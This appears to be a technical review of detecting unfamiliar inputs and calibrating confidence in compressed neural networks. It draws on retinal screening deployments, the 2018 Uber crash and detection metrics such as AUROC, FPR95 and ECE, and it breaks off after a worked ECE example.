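# Detecting unfamiliar inputs and calibrating confidence in neural networks on limited hardware

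## Background: confidence, unfamiliar inputs and compressed networks

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as photographs or sound clips, into a fixed list of classes. With each answer it produces a number between 0 and 1, which people usually read as how sure the answer is. Many classifiers now run on phones, in vehicles and on microcontrollers (low-power chips with memory counted in kilobytes), so they have to be small. Besides good answers, engineers want these networks to flag inputs unlike their training data, which is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. They also want the stated confidence to match how often answers with that confidence are right, which is called calibration.

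### From class scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score per class, called the logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to one by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose an app that tells dogs, cats and rabbits apart computes the logits 5, 2 and 1 for a photograph. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, their sum is about 158.5, and the probability of "dog" is 148.4 / 158.5, or about 0.94. The app answers "dog", and 0.94 is its confidence.

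Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −5, −8 and −9 give the same 0.94, although every score is now low. The exponential also exaggerates these differences, so raising the top logit from 5 to 7 increases confidence to 0.99. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used this fast growth to explain why softmax seldom spreads its probability evenly, even for inputs that fit no class.

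A classifier's probabilities must add up to one over its list of classes, and an ordinary list has no entry for "none of these". A classifier of dogs, cats and rabbits therefore assigns a photograph of a toaster, or a rectangle of static, to one of those three classes. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Bosco (2026), in *Uncertainty and Out of Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, a seminar from the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, showed that a digit classifier also assigned Japanese characters and small colour photographs to digits, mostly with high confidence. Bosco argues that the top softmax probability indicates which known class is most likely, but not whether the input is familiar.

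A confidence of 91% on static is absurd as a probability, but it can still be useful for ranking inputs. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise test, real digits tended to get even higher confidence than noise, so a detector that used confidence alone ranked a noise image as more suspicious than a real digit about 90% of the time. This is why the top softmax probability became the standard baseline for detection. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as nontrivial to beat.

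### Detection and calibration are different jobs

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes OOD detection as a score, a threshold and a decision. The detector computes a score S(x) for how unfamiliar the input x looks, and flags the input if S(x) is at or above a threshold λ. The score can come from anything inside the network. The choice that takes the least computation is one minus the confidence. With λ at 0.3, the dog photograph scores 0.06 and passes, while an input with confidence 0.6 scores 0.4 and is flagged. A lower threshold flags more unfamiliar inputs but also more familiar ones, so the right setting depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. After flagging an input, the device can withhold its answer or pass the input to a person or a larger model.

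Zhang and colleagues noted that earlier work had mostly left the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) undefined. They proposed that a source of inputs is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. Under this definition, pictures of cars are OOD for an animal classifier, because a car with its correct label never appears among labelled animals.

Calibration has a one-line definition. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network perfectly calibrated if

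P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the class the network picks, Y the right class and P̂ the confidence. Take 100 answers that each came with a confidence of 0.8: if the network is calibrated, about 80 of them are right. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident. The condition concerns groups of answers, since a single answer is simply right or wrong, and Guo and colleagues note that no real network meets it exactly. It also concerns inputs from some particular distribution. The methods they test for repairing calibration assume that the data used for the repair and the data met afterwards come from the same source, so good calibration on familiar inputs carries no promise about anything else.

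A network can be well calibrated on familiar inputs, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and still fail to detect unfamiliar ones. The reverse is also possible. A network that gives a confidence of 0.7 on every input and is right on 70% of familiar ones is perfectly calibrated on those, but its confidence is useless for detection because unfamiliar inputs get the same score. If another network gives 0.99 on every familiar input and 0.90 on every unfamiliar one, a threshold of 0.95 separates the two groups perfectly. But if that network is right on only 80% of familiar inputs, it is overconfident on them by 19 percentage points.

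A related task is failure detection, which means flagging every answer that is likely to be wrong, whatever the reason. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated it separately from OOD detection. The two tasks differ because a network can also be wrong about familiar inputs, such as when it classifies a blurred 7 as a 1.

### A foggy dog and a horse

Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways that call for opposite responses. The first is covariate shift, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), that leaves the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), unchanged. For example, a user might point the pet app at a dog in thick fog. The picture looks unlike the sunny photographs in the training set, but "dog" is still the right answer and one of the labels the app can give. The second is semantic shift, which *Leveraging Intermediate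 Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as the appearance of new classes. If the user points the app at a horse, none of its labels is right.

If an app's network was trained on dogs but not horses, the app should refuse to name a horse. It should still name a dog photographed in fog, as long as the network can recognize it. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) turned this into a test in which a detector has to flag new classes and accept familiar classes under changed conditions.

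Under covariate shift, a device should keep answering only while its accuracy holds. *QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) reports an image classifier that was right on 89% of clean pictures but only 25% of corrupted versions of the same kinds of picture. At 25%, the device should hold back even though a right label exists, and perhaps alert an engineer that its lens has fogged over. This rule is hard to apply because a device in the field has no labels from which to compute its accuracy.

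Papers use the term "OOD" differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* applies it to both kinds of shift, whereas Zhang and colleagues count the foggy dog as in-distribution (ID), meaning an input the network is meant to handle. A detector that flags every foggy dog therefore succeeds under the broader definition and fails under the narrower one. Most detection benchmarks use the narrower definition, in which an OOD input belongs to none of the trained classes.

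### How engineers shrink a network

Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits without changing the network's structure. It can apply to weights, which are fixed after training, and to activations, which the network computes for each input. Both usually start with 16 or 32 bits. Quantization rounds each number to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid, which has 256 points at 8 bits and 16 points at 4 bits. The step between neighbouring points is (max − min) / (2^b − 1), where b is the number of bits (*PD-Quant*, 2022). On a grid from −1 to 1, the step is 2/255, or about 0.008, at 8 bits and 2/15, or about 0.13, at 4 bits. A weight of 0.30 then becomes about 0.302 at 8 bits and 0.333 at 4 bits. Each layer sums many products of these rounded numbers, and some of the error reaches the logits, so *An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural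 Networks* (Xia, Ha and colleagues, 2021) treats quantization as noise added to the network's outputs.

Quantization also requires choosing a range. It clips numbers outside the range to the nearest edge, but widening the range to include them makes every step coarser. Including a single outlying weight of 10 would extend the range to −1 to 10 and raise the 4-bit step from 0.13 to 0.73 for every weight. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) describes the choice as a trade-off between clipping error and rounding error.

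Quantization is popular because it saves memory and computation. According to Nagel and colleagues, going from 32 to 8 bits cuts the memory for stored numbers by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. Das, Cheng and colleagues calculate in *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) that a language model with 7 billion parameters takes 28 GB at 32 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Labels such as W4A8 give the bit widths, in this case 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Post-training quantization converts a trained network without retraining it, while quantization-aware training imitates the rounding during training so that the network can adapt. The survey *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026) reports that engineers widely use post-training quantization at 8 bits, and recommends the more demanding quantization-aware training below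 8 bits.

Pruning removes single weights, whole filters or whole layers from a network. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) studies a version that sets a growing share of the weights to zero during training, so that at 90% pruning at most one weight in ten still contributes. Removing weights does not guarantee a smaller or faster program. When Das and colleagues pruned and then quantized some small language models, the stored files grew by 21% to 49%, because the remaining weights no longer lined up with the blocks that the storage format uses.

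Distillation trains a new, small network (the student) to imitate a larger network or a group of networks (the teacher). The student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to all the classes, which carry more information than a single label. For example, they can show that a particular dog looks a little like a cat and hardly at all like a rabbit. One phone app in the survey by Das and colleagues uses a distilled network to identify leaf diseases. Its developers distilled four networks with a combined accuracy of 99.15% into one small network, then quantized it to 8 bits. The quantized network had an accuracy of 97.46%.

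Other networks are small by design. The MobileNet family uses a kind of layer that needs only a few weights for each output. TinyNAS, the search tool in a system called MCUNet, looks for good designs automatically. According to *Tiny Collaborative Inference for Occlusion-Robust Object Detection* (2026), it limits its search to layer sizes, depths and strides that suit a microcontroller. Compressing a small network further can sharply reduce its accuracy. When Nagel and colleagues converted MobileNetV2 to 8 bits in the most straightforward way, its accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from 71.72% to 0.12%, about the same as guessing. Some channels had far larger weights than others, so a single grid of 8-bit values could not represent them all accurately. After the researchers evened out the channels, accuracy rose to 70.92%.

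### Two meanings of "calibration"

Papers on quantization often use the word "calibration", but with a different meaning. In *Neural Network Quantization for Efficient Inference* (2021), it means choosing the range of the number grid. Weights are known in advance, but activations depend on the input, so engineers run sample inputs through the network to see how large the activations get. These samples are called "calibration data". For language models, a common amount is 128 passages of unlabeled text, as Williams and Aletras report in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (2023).

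The choice of calibration samples can affect a pruned network's accuracy. Williams and Aletras pruned one language model ten times, each time using a different set of samples from the same collection of web text, and its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions ranged from 66.4% to 73.0%. But the procedure uses no labels, so it cannot compare confidence with correctness. A network can therefore undergo this kind of "calibration" and still be badly calibrated in the sense of Guo and colleagues.

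### Why small networks raise a concern

People usually judge a compressed network by comparing its average accuracy on a benchmark with that of the original. If the two are close, they assume that little has been lost. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call this the predominant practice for language models, and Hooker and colleagues said much the same about image classifiers five years earlier.

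Accuracy, however, depends only on which logit is largest. If compression turns the logits 5, 2 and 1 into 3, 2 and 1, the answer is still "dog", but the confidence drops from 0.94 to 0.67. An accuracy test would not detect the change, but a device set to withhold answers below 0.8 would now withhold this one. Compression could also raise confidence in wrong answers, which would be worse because the device would then act on them.

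Average accuracy can hide changes in a model's answers. Dutta and colleagues found that compressing language models turned some right answers into wrong ones and a similar number of wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy hardly changed. Xia and colleagues suggest that accuracy can stay stable because rounding noise mostly changes low-confidence answers, many of which were already wrong. For image classifiers, Hooker and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 76.68% to 76.46%, but that accuracy on 119 of the 1,000 classes shifted significantly relative to the average. At their significance level, about 50 classes would do so by chance. In the most extreme case, Das and colleagues pruned a language model and partly retrained it. It still scored 71% on yes-or-no questions, but it gave the same answer to 97% of them. With "yes" and "no" questions weighted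 equally, it scored 52.6%, where guessing would score 50%.

These findings are mostly about the networks' answers and don't show whether compression raises or lowers their confidence. Compression might even improve calibration. Guo and colleagues found that calibration error grew as they made networks deeper and wider, which gives some reason to hope that small networks are better calibrated. This has to be measured, and comparing average accuracies would not show it.

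The places where these networks run can also make errors harder to catch. Das and colleagues list offline use among the attractions of local models, but an offline device cannot send a doubtful input to a larger model or a person. Ghanathe and Wilton write that tiny devices often sit in remote places where nobody supplies the true labels, so errors can accumulate unnoticed. These concerns apply less to phones, which are usually online and have an owner looking at the screen.

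The best-known remedies require much more computation, and some also require more memory. A deep ensemble trains several networks separately and treats their disagreement as a sign of doubt, so five networks need about five times the memory and five times the computation. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra memory by using one network, but runs it repeatedly on the same input with a different random part switched off each time. In *SNAP-UQ* (2025), Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues consider both methods impractical on hardware that runs on milliwatts, and *TCUQ* (2025) also rules out repeated runs on such devices. Both papers propose lighter methods of their own, as do Ghanathe and Wilton, so these researchers have an interest in making the established methods look impractical. But the extra computation follows directly from the number of runs, and Bosco, writing for a company that sells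 the chips, also judges ensembles unsuitable for embedded systems.

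## Why the safeguards are asked for: field reports and safety rules

When a device withholds an answer because an input looks wrong, somebody still has to deal with that input. How much trouble this causes depends on how often it happens and on what the people around the device can do next. In a well-documented case in Thailand, Google's software for detecting eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photographs that nurses took in ordinary clinics.

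### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if doctors do not catch it early. It shows up in photographs of the back of the eye, so a nurse can take the picture and a specialist elsewhere can read it. Thailand had only about 200 such specialists for around 4.5 million patients, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), a report in MIT Technology Review.

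For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. Without the software, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and typically got results one to two weeks later. Some sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message and usually had an answer within days. Most nurses felt able to spot the disease but not to judge its severity. One told the researchers, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

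Google's software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%. If a photograph's quality fell below a set threshold, the software labelled it "ungradable" and gave no diagnosis. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that blur or a dark area might hide the anatomy needed for a definite result. This is covariate shift, because the eye still has a correct diagnosis but the photograph may not hold enough information to reach it.

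Conditions in the clinics made poor photographs common. Google had trained the software on high-quality scans, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. *AI in the "Real World"* (Okolo, 2020), a case study of the deployment, also mentions a lack of rooms suited to taking good retinal photographs. *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Retinal Physician, 2026), a clinical review, reports that 8% to 39% of images in Thai screening were rejected. It does not explain the range, but large differences in conditions between clinics could account for it.

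Conditions can be harder still in poorer countries. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes screening there by field workers with minimal training, who use handheld cameras in medical camps and public spaces, usually without drops to widen the pupil. Earlier research cited in the paper found that handheld cameras and undilated pupils lower the proportion of gradable images by about 20%.

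In the Thai study, a rejected photograph at first led to a referral to a specialist at another clinic on another day, much as a positive result did. For some patients this meant losing a day's work or making a long trip without a car. Okolo adds that a false alarm could cause emotional as well as financial harm.

Nurses also lost time retaking rejected photographs and sometimes trying to edit them, at clinics that already had too many patients. They found rejections especially frustrating when they believed the photograph showed a healthy eye and the follow-up appointment was unnecessary.

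Some of the delay came from the clinic's internet connection, which was often slow. The software ran in the cloud, so every photograph had to be uploaded. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic could screen only 10 of them in the first two hours. A network small enough to run on the camera or a nearby computer would avoid the upload delay, though not the rejections for poor image quality.

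Beede writes that the team stopped automatically referring patients with ungradable photographs and instead had eye specialists review the photographs together with the patients' medical records. Beede, who worked for Google, says this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures. The change also takes up the time of eye specialists, whose scarcity was the reason for the software.

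When the software worked, nurses could identify a positive case at once and refer the patient sooner. Some hoped to use its results to convince doctors who dismissed the nurses' own readings. The eye doctor Michael Abramoff, who runs a company with a competing product, told MIT Technology Review that such software should fit into a process where people discuss sources of uncertainty rather than simply reject them. The revised procedure came closer to this because a person now checked doubtful photographs before the patient had to travel.

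### Later studies of the same software

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the software's accuracy in a trial at nine primary care sites in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. The analysis covered 7,651 patients, and regional retina specialists checked every image. The software caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists caught 84.8%. The software correctly cleared 95.4% of patients without sight-threatening disease, and the specialists cleared 95.5%.

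In that trial, 31.5% of patients received a referral. The figure combines referrals for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it does not show how many people had to travel because of a bad photograph. The trial also excluded patients if staff could not photograph either eye, so some of the most difficult cases never reached the software.

In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the trial, Yuan and Lee (2022) were more cautious about its practical value. They thought software might judge image quality more objectively than hurried staff, but called this benefit and several others "implied but unproven". They also saw no validated solutions to the slow internet and camera problems. They added that a referral is of limited use if the health system has no specialist to see the patient.

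*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest count of rejected images. It used a random sample of 4,537 patients, with one photograph each, from 45 sites that had used the algorithm. US ophthalmologists then graded the same photographs. The algorithm had rejected 947 of them (20.9%) as ungradable for retinopathy, and the ophthalmologists rejected 596 (13.1%). Even if the algorithm's rejections included all 596 of those, the other 351 (37% of its rejections) were photographs that the ophthalmologists could grade.

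The developers deliberately set this strict threshold so that the diagnostic network would receive better pictures, though Brant and colleagues write that each institution could in principle choose another setting. The software caught 97.0% of severe cases, but this figure covers only photographs that were good enough to grade. The programme referred patients with ungradable photographs anyway, so rejection did not in itself cause it to miss disease, but it did give the eye clinics more people to examine.

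The software rejected 32.5% of photographs of people over 60 and 14.9% of photographs of younger people, although staff could take up to three pictures of each eye and use drops if all of them failed. The researchers suspect that pupils that do not open fully and clouding inside the eye caused the difference, but they had no images of the front of the eye to confirm this. If they are right, better lighting or training would solve only part of the problem.

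Hassidim and Chou (2026) report in *Google Research at The Check Up* that the programme has grown to more than one million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia, and that a diagnosis can take as little as two minutes. They give no rejection rate, but if the Indian rate applied everywhere, the software would have given no diagnosis in about 200,000 of those screenings.

### What a rejected photograph means

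People also disagree about which photographs are too poor to read. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* reports that human readers' rejection rates in an urban screening programme ranged from 3% to 27%. A rejection rate of 20% is therefore hard to judge without knowing who or what it is compared with.

In an earlier study with Thai images, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), adjudicators settled a sample of disagreements between the software and regional graders. When the disagreement was about whether a photograph was gradable for retinopathy, they agreed with the software 70.9% of the time. When it was about whether a photograph was gradable for swelling of the central retina, they agreed with the software and the graders equally often. The software's quality check was therefore better than the regional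 graders' judgement for one of the two conditions, though the Indian results suggest that it was stricter than specialists would be.

Whether a rejection should lead to a referral depends on what a specialist is likely to find. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports on 3,567 people whose first screening photographs were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some and 28.4% again had ungradable photographs. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* covers 799 patients in a US programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives who had a full eye examination within a year of an ungradable result. Sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them than among other patients.

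On this evidence, an ungradable photograph is at most a weak sign of serious retinopathy. But *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* gives a reason to refer these patients anyway, since about half of them have some significant eye disease. These findings can all be true if much of that disease is something other than retinopathy, such as the clouding that spoils the photograph. A clinic that screens only for retinopathy might then reasonably ask for a second photograph, while one concerned with general eye health might prefer a referral.

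MDedge reported on a US study in which 42.5% of the retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% in specialty settings. Some of the primary care images showed no retina at all, only an eyelid or the curtains on the wall. These are OOD inputs in the strict sense, because no retinopathy grade applies to them. A detector would be most useful while the patient is still in the chair, since the photographer could retake the picture. Better training would also help. Jennifer Lim, who directs the retina service at the University of Illinois Chicago, told The Hospitalist that photographers need monitoring as well as initial instruction.

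### The 2018 Uber crash

A moving car leaves no time to take a second photograph. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system did in the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

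Uber's system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. An ordinary classifier has no such option. The system never labelled the woman as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still, out of the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, out of the car's way |
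| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, out of the car's way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

Two design choices made these changing labels dangerous. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was crossing the road. The system also assumed that every unknown object was standing still, and didn't treat the object as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

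When the system detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so the system sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the woman.

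The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road because of a personal cell phone, not the software, as the probable cause. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Contributing factors included Uber's weak safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

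It is less clear what a better detector of unfamiliar inputs would have changed. The system had already labelled the woman as unknown 5.2 seconds before impact, but the label did not make it more cautious. The car had room to stop at that point, even though the system limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.8 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, and the car was still about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact.

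A rule to slow down for any unknown object on the road, or any object whose label keeps changing, might therefore have saved the woman's life. But it would also have made the car slow down for many harmless objects, and one crash is not enough to estimate how many. An early alert to the operator would have been less disruptive, although frequent alerts are easy to ignore. The NTSB's timeline doesn't show whether calibrated confidence would have helped, because it lists labels and predicted paths but no confidence values.

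Uber later changed the system to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to let the car brake as hard as the system's limits allowed to lessen an unavoidable collision. It also made the car's factory-fitted safety systems available during automated driving. These changes make the car depend less on correct labels, which helps whether or not it can recognize an unfamiliar object.

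### What the rules asked for

By the time of the crash report, the US federal road-safety agency had published three versions of a policy on automated vehicles, but the NTSB found that they gave no means of evaluating a driving system. Without federal safety regulations or detailed guidance, some states wrote their own requirements for testing.

The first version of the federal policy, in 2016, introduced the operational design domain, a description of the conditions a system is built for, including speed range, road types, area and environment. Keeping a car inside its domain should reduce the number of unfamiliar inputs it encounters. Uber's software, for example, would start only on routes the company had already mapped, though it left the operator to judge whether the weather was suitable.

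The Tempe crash shows that limiting where and when a system runs cannot replace checking each input. The car was on a mapped route, on a dry road with street lighting, and within the speed Uber allowed for testing. Uber had not restricted testing at night. Although these conditions were all permitted, the system failed to identify a person crossing away from a crosswalk.

MIT Technology Review wrote in 2020 that the standards medical software had to meet for clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for Europe's CE mark focused primarily on accuracy and did not explicitly require that a product improve patients' outcomes. Google's eye software had a CE mark, which covered its use in the Thai clinics.

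Approved products can also differ widely in how much work they create. Retinal Physician describes an evaluation of eight CE-marked systems on more than 200,000 screening visits in London. Depending on the system, 4.3% to 61.4% of visits where the patient had no visible retinopathy were wrongly flagged. A clinic with few specialists might be unable to use a system near the top of that range.

Some health standards set numerical requirements. England's eye-screening programme, for example, requires its human graders to catch more than 85% of the cases that need a referral. But this only tests diagnosis, so a grader or a program could pass and still give a confident answer about a photograph that should not be graded.

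Monitoring after approval could catch some of these problems. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* warns that patients and surroundings may change after a product's launch and affect its performance in unexpected ways. Brant and colleagues recommend that companies publish clinical performance data, and cite the FDA's guiding principles on machine learning to support monitoring. To their knowledge, their 2025 study was the first large-scale analysis of this kind for any approved AI product in eye care, although the FDA had cleared the first such product in 2018.

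Measuring accuracy in this way requires experts to grade the images again. Counting rejected inputs takes much less work because it doesn't require correct answers. If one clinic's rejection rate suddenly doubled, an engineer would have good reason to check its camera. The count would not reveal mistakes on photographs that the software accepted, so it could supplement expert grading but not replace it.

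Brant and colleagues also warn that an update meant to improve a model may make it worse. The same concern applies to compression. If a company tests its software in clinics and later quantizes the network to fit it into a handheld camera, the earlier results would not show how many photographs the new version rejects or how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The company would have to measure both again, ideally with photographs from the same clinics.

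Very little published field evidence concerns compressed networks. The Thai software ran in the cloud, and Uber's vehicle carried eleven cameras, eight radars and a laser scanner, so neither case resembles a network on a cheap low-power chip. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* comes closer. The researchers trained computationally efficient networks to recognize ungradable photographs, with portable cameras in mind, and used images that field workers had taken in a community screening programme. But they tested the networks on stored images and had no outside set of handheld photographs for comparison. Their results do not show how often such a network would turn patients away in a working clinic, or whether further compression would raise or lower that rate.

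## How detection and calibration are scored

A company that retests its detector and confidence calibration after compressing its network needs more than one measure. A detector can flag familiar inputs or accept unfamiliar ones, and confidence scores can be too high or too low, rank answers in the wrong order, or both. A detector that scores well on one common measure can also do badly on another.

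### Ranking and thresholds

The most common measure for detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags against the share of familiar (ID) inputs that it flags by mistake, at every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher suspicion score than a random ID input, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose three familiar photographs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.5 and 0.9. The unfamiliar photograph has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

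AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure how hard it is to choose a good threshold. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, simulated a detector with an AUROC above 95% whose scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs lay very close together. A small error in the threshold would make it flag many familiar inputs or miss many unfamiliar ones. They proposed a measure that rewards wide separation, but they acknowledge that rescaling the scores changes its value. Rescaling the scores and the threshold together changes no decisions, so a better value does not always mean a better detector.

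FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. The name stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", so its meaning depends on which class counts as positive, and researchers disagree about that.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detection method ODIN, treats ID inputs as positive and so uses the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged by mistake. Both conventions are still in use. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts OOD inputs accepted as ID, while *What Information Matters?* (2026) counts ID inputs flagged as OOD. Humblot-Renaux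 and colleagues found that some papers do not state which convention they use. From here on, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted.

This version is easier to use in practice because an engineer can set the threshold from familiar inputs alone. The other version needs a sample of unfamiliar inputs, and the threshold changes with the sample. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to benchmarks that choose a new threshold for each OOD dataset, since a device in use needs one threshold for all the inputs it receives.

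Their test of ODIN shows how much results can vary at a fixed threshold. The network had learned to classify small photographs into ten classes. With a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images, ODIN missed 4.3% of images from one unfamiliar collection, 11.4% from another and 50.9% from a collection of house numbers. Its AUROC on the house numbers was 89.9%, despite the high miss rate at this threshold. A stricter threshold, chosen using a separate OOD collection, cut the misses to 17.0% but flagged 19.6% of familiar images.

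Neither AUROC nor FPR95 fully works for networks that first have to find objects in a picture. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that both measures leave out unknown objects the network misses entirely, because those objects receive no score. In a car, such misses could be the worst errors the network makes.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose a device receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. Its detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and has an FPR95 of 60%.

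| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| OOD inputs | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

The detector raises 535 alarms, of which 40, or about 7.5%, are real. If half of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, the same detector would raise 2,250 alarms, of which 2,000, or 89%, would be real. AUROC and FPR95 would be the same in both cases.

A detector that caught all 100 OOD inputs at the same 5% false alarm rate would still raise 495 false alarms, and only 17% of its alarms would be real. To make half the alarms real while catching 40 OOD inputs, an engineer would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.4%. Whether 495 false alarms are acceptable depends on what each one leads to, such as a quick second photograph or a trip to another clinic.

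Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches. AUPR-out is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds, with OOD inputs as the class to be found. Guessing gives an AUPR-out equal to the share of OOD inputs in the test, which is 1% in the example and 50% in a balanced test. An AUPR-out of 30% would therefore be far better than guessing in the example but worse than guessing in a balanced test.

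*What Information Matters?* recommends this kind of measure when OOD inputs are rare, because AUROC can then look too optimistic. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general rule that rarity makes it the better choice. They prove that, with OOD inputs as the positive class,

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPR-out = 1 − P(ID) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)],

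where t is the score of a random OOD input, E is the average over such inputs, and FPR(t) is the share of ID inputs that score above t. P(score > t) is the share of all inputs above t, or the alarm rate. In the example, the expression inside the second formula gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.05 / 0.0535 = 0.075, which is the precision.

Dividing by the alarm rate gives more weight to mistakes among the most suspicious inputs, where alarms are few. AUPR-out therefore suits a team that can check only the top of the list. If missing an unfamiliar input is much worse than a false alarm, the OOD inputs further down the list matter more, and AUPR-out gives them the least weight. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on how people will use the scores. They also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the origin of the rule about rarity and found that authors often repeated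 it without a citation or cited papers that had not argued it.

### Scoring confidence

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo and colleagues compute it by sorting answers into M bins of equal width according to their confidence:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, n is the number of all answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence in the bin. Suppose a network gives 100 answers:

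| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

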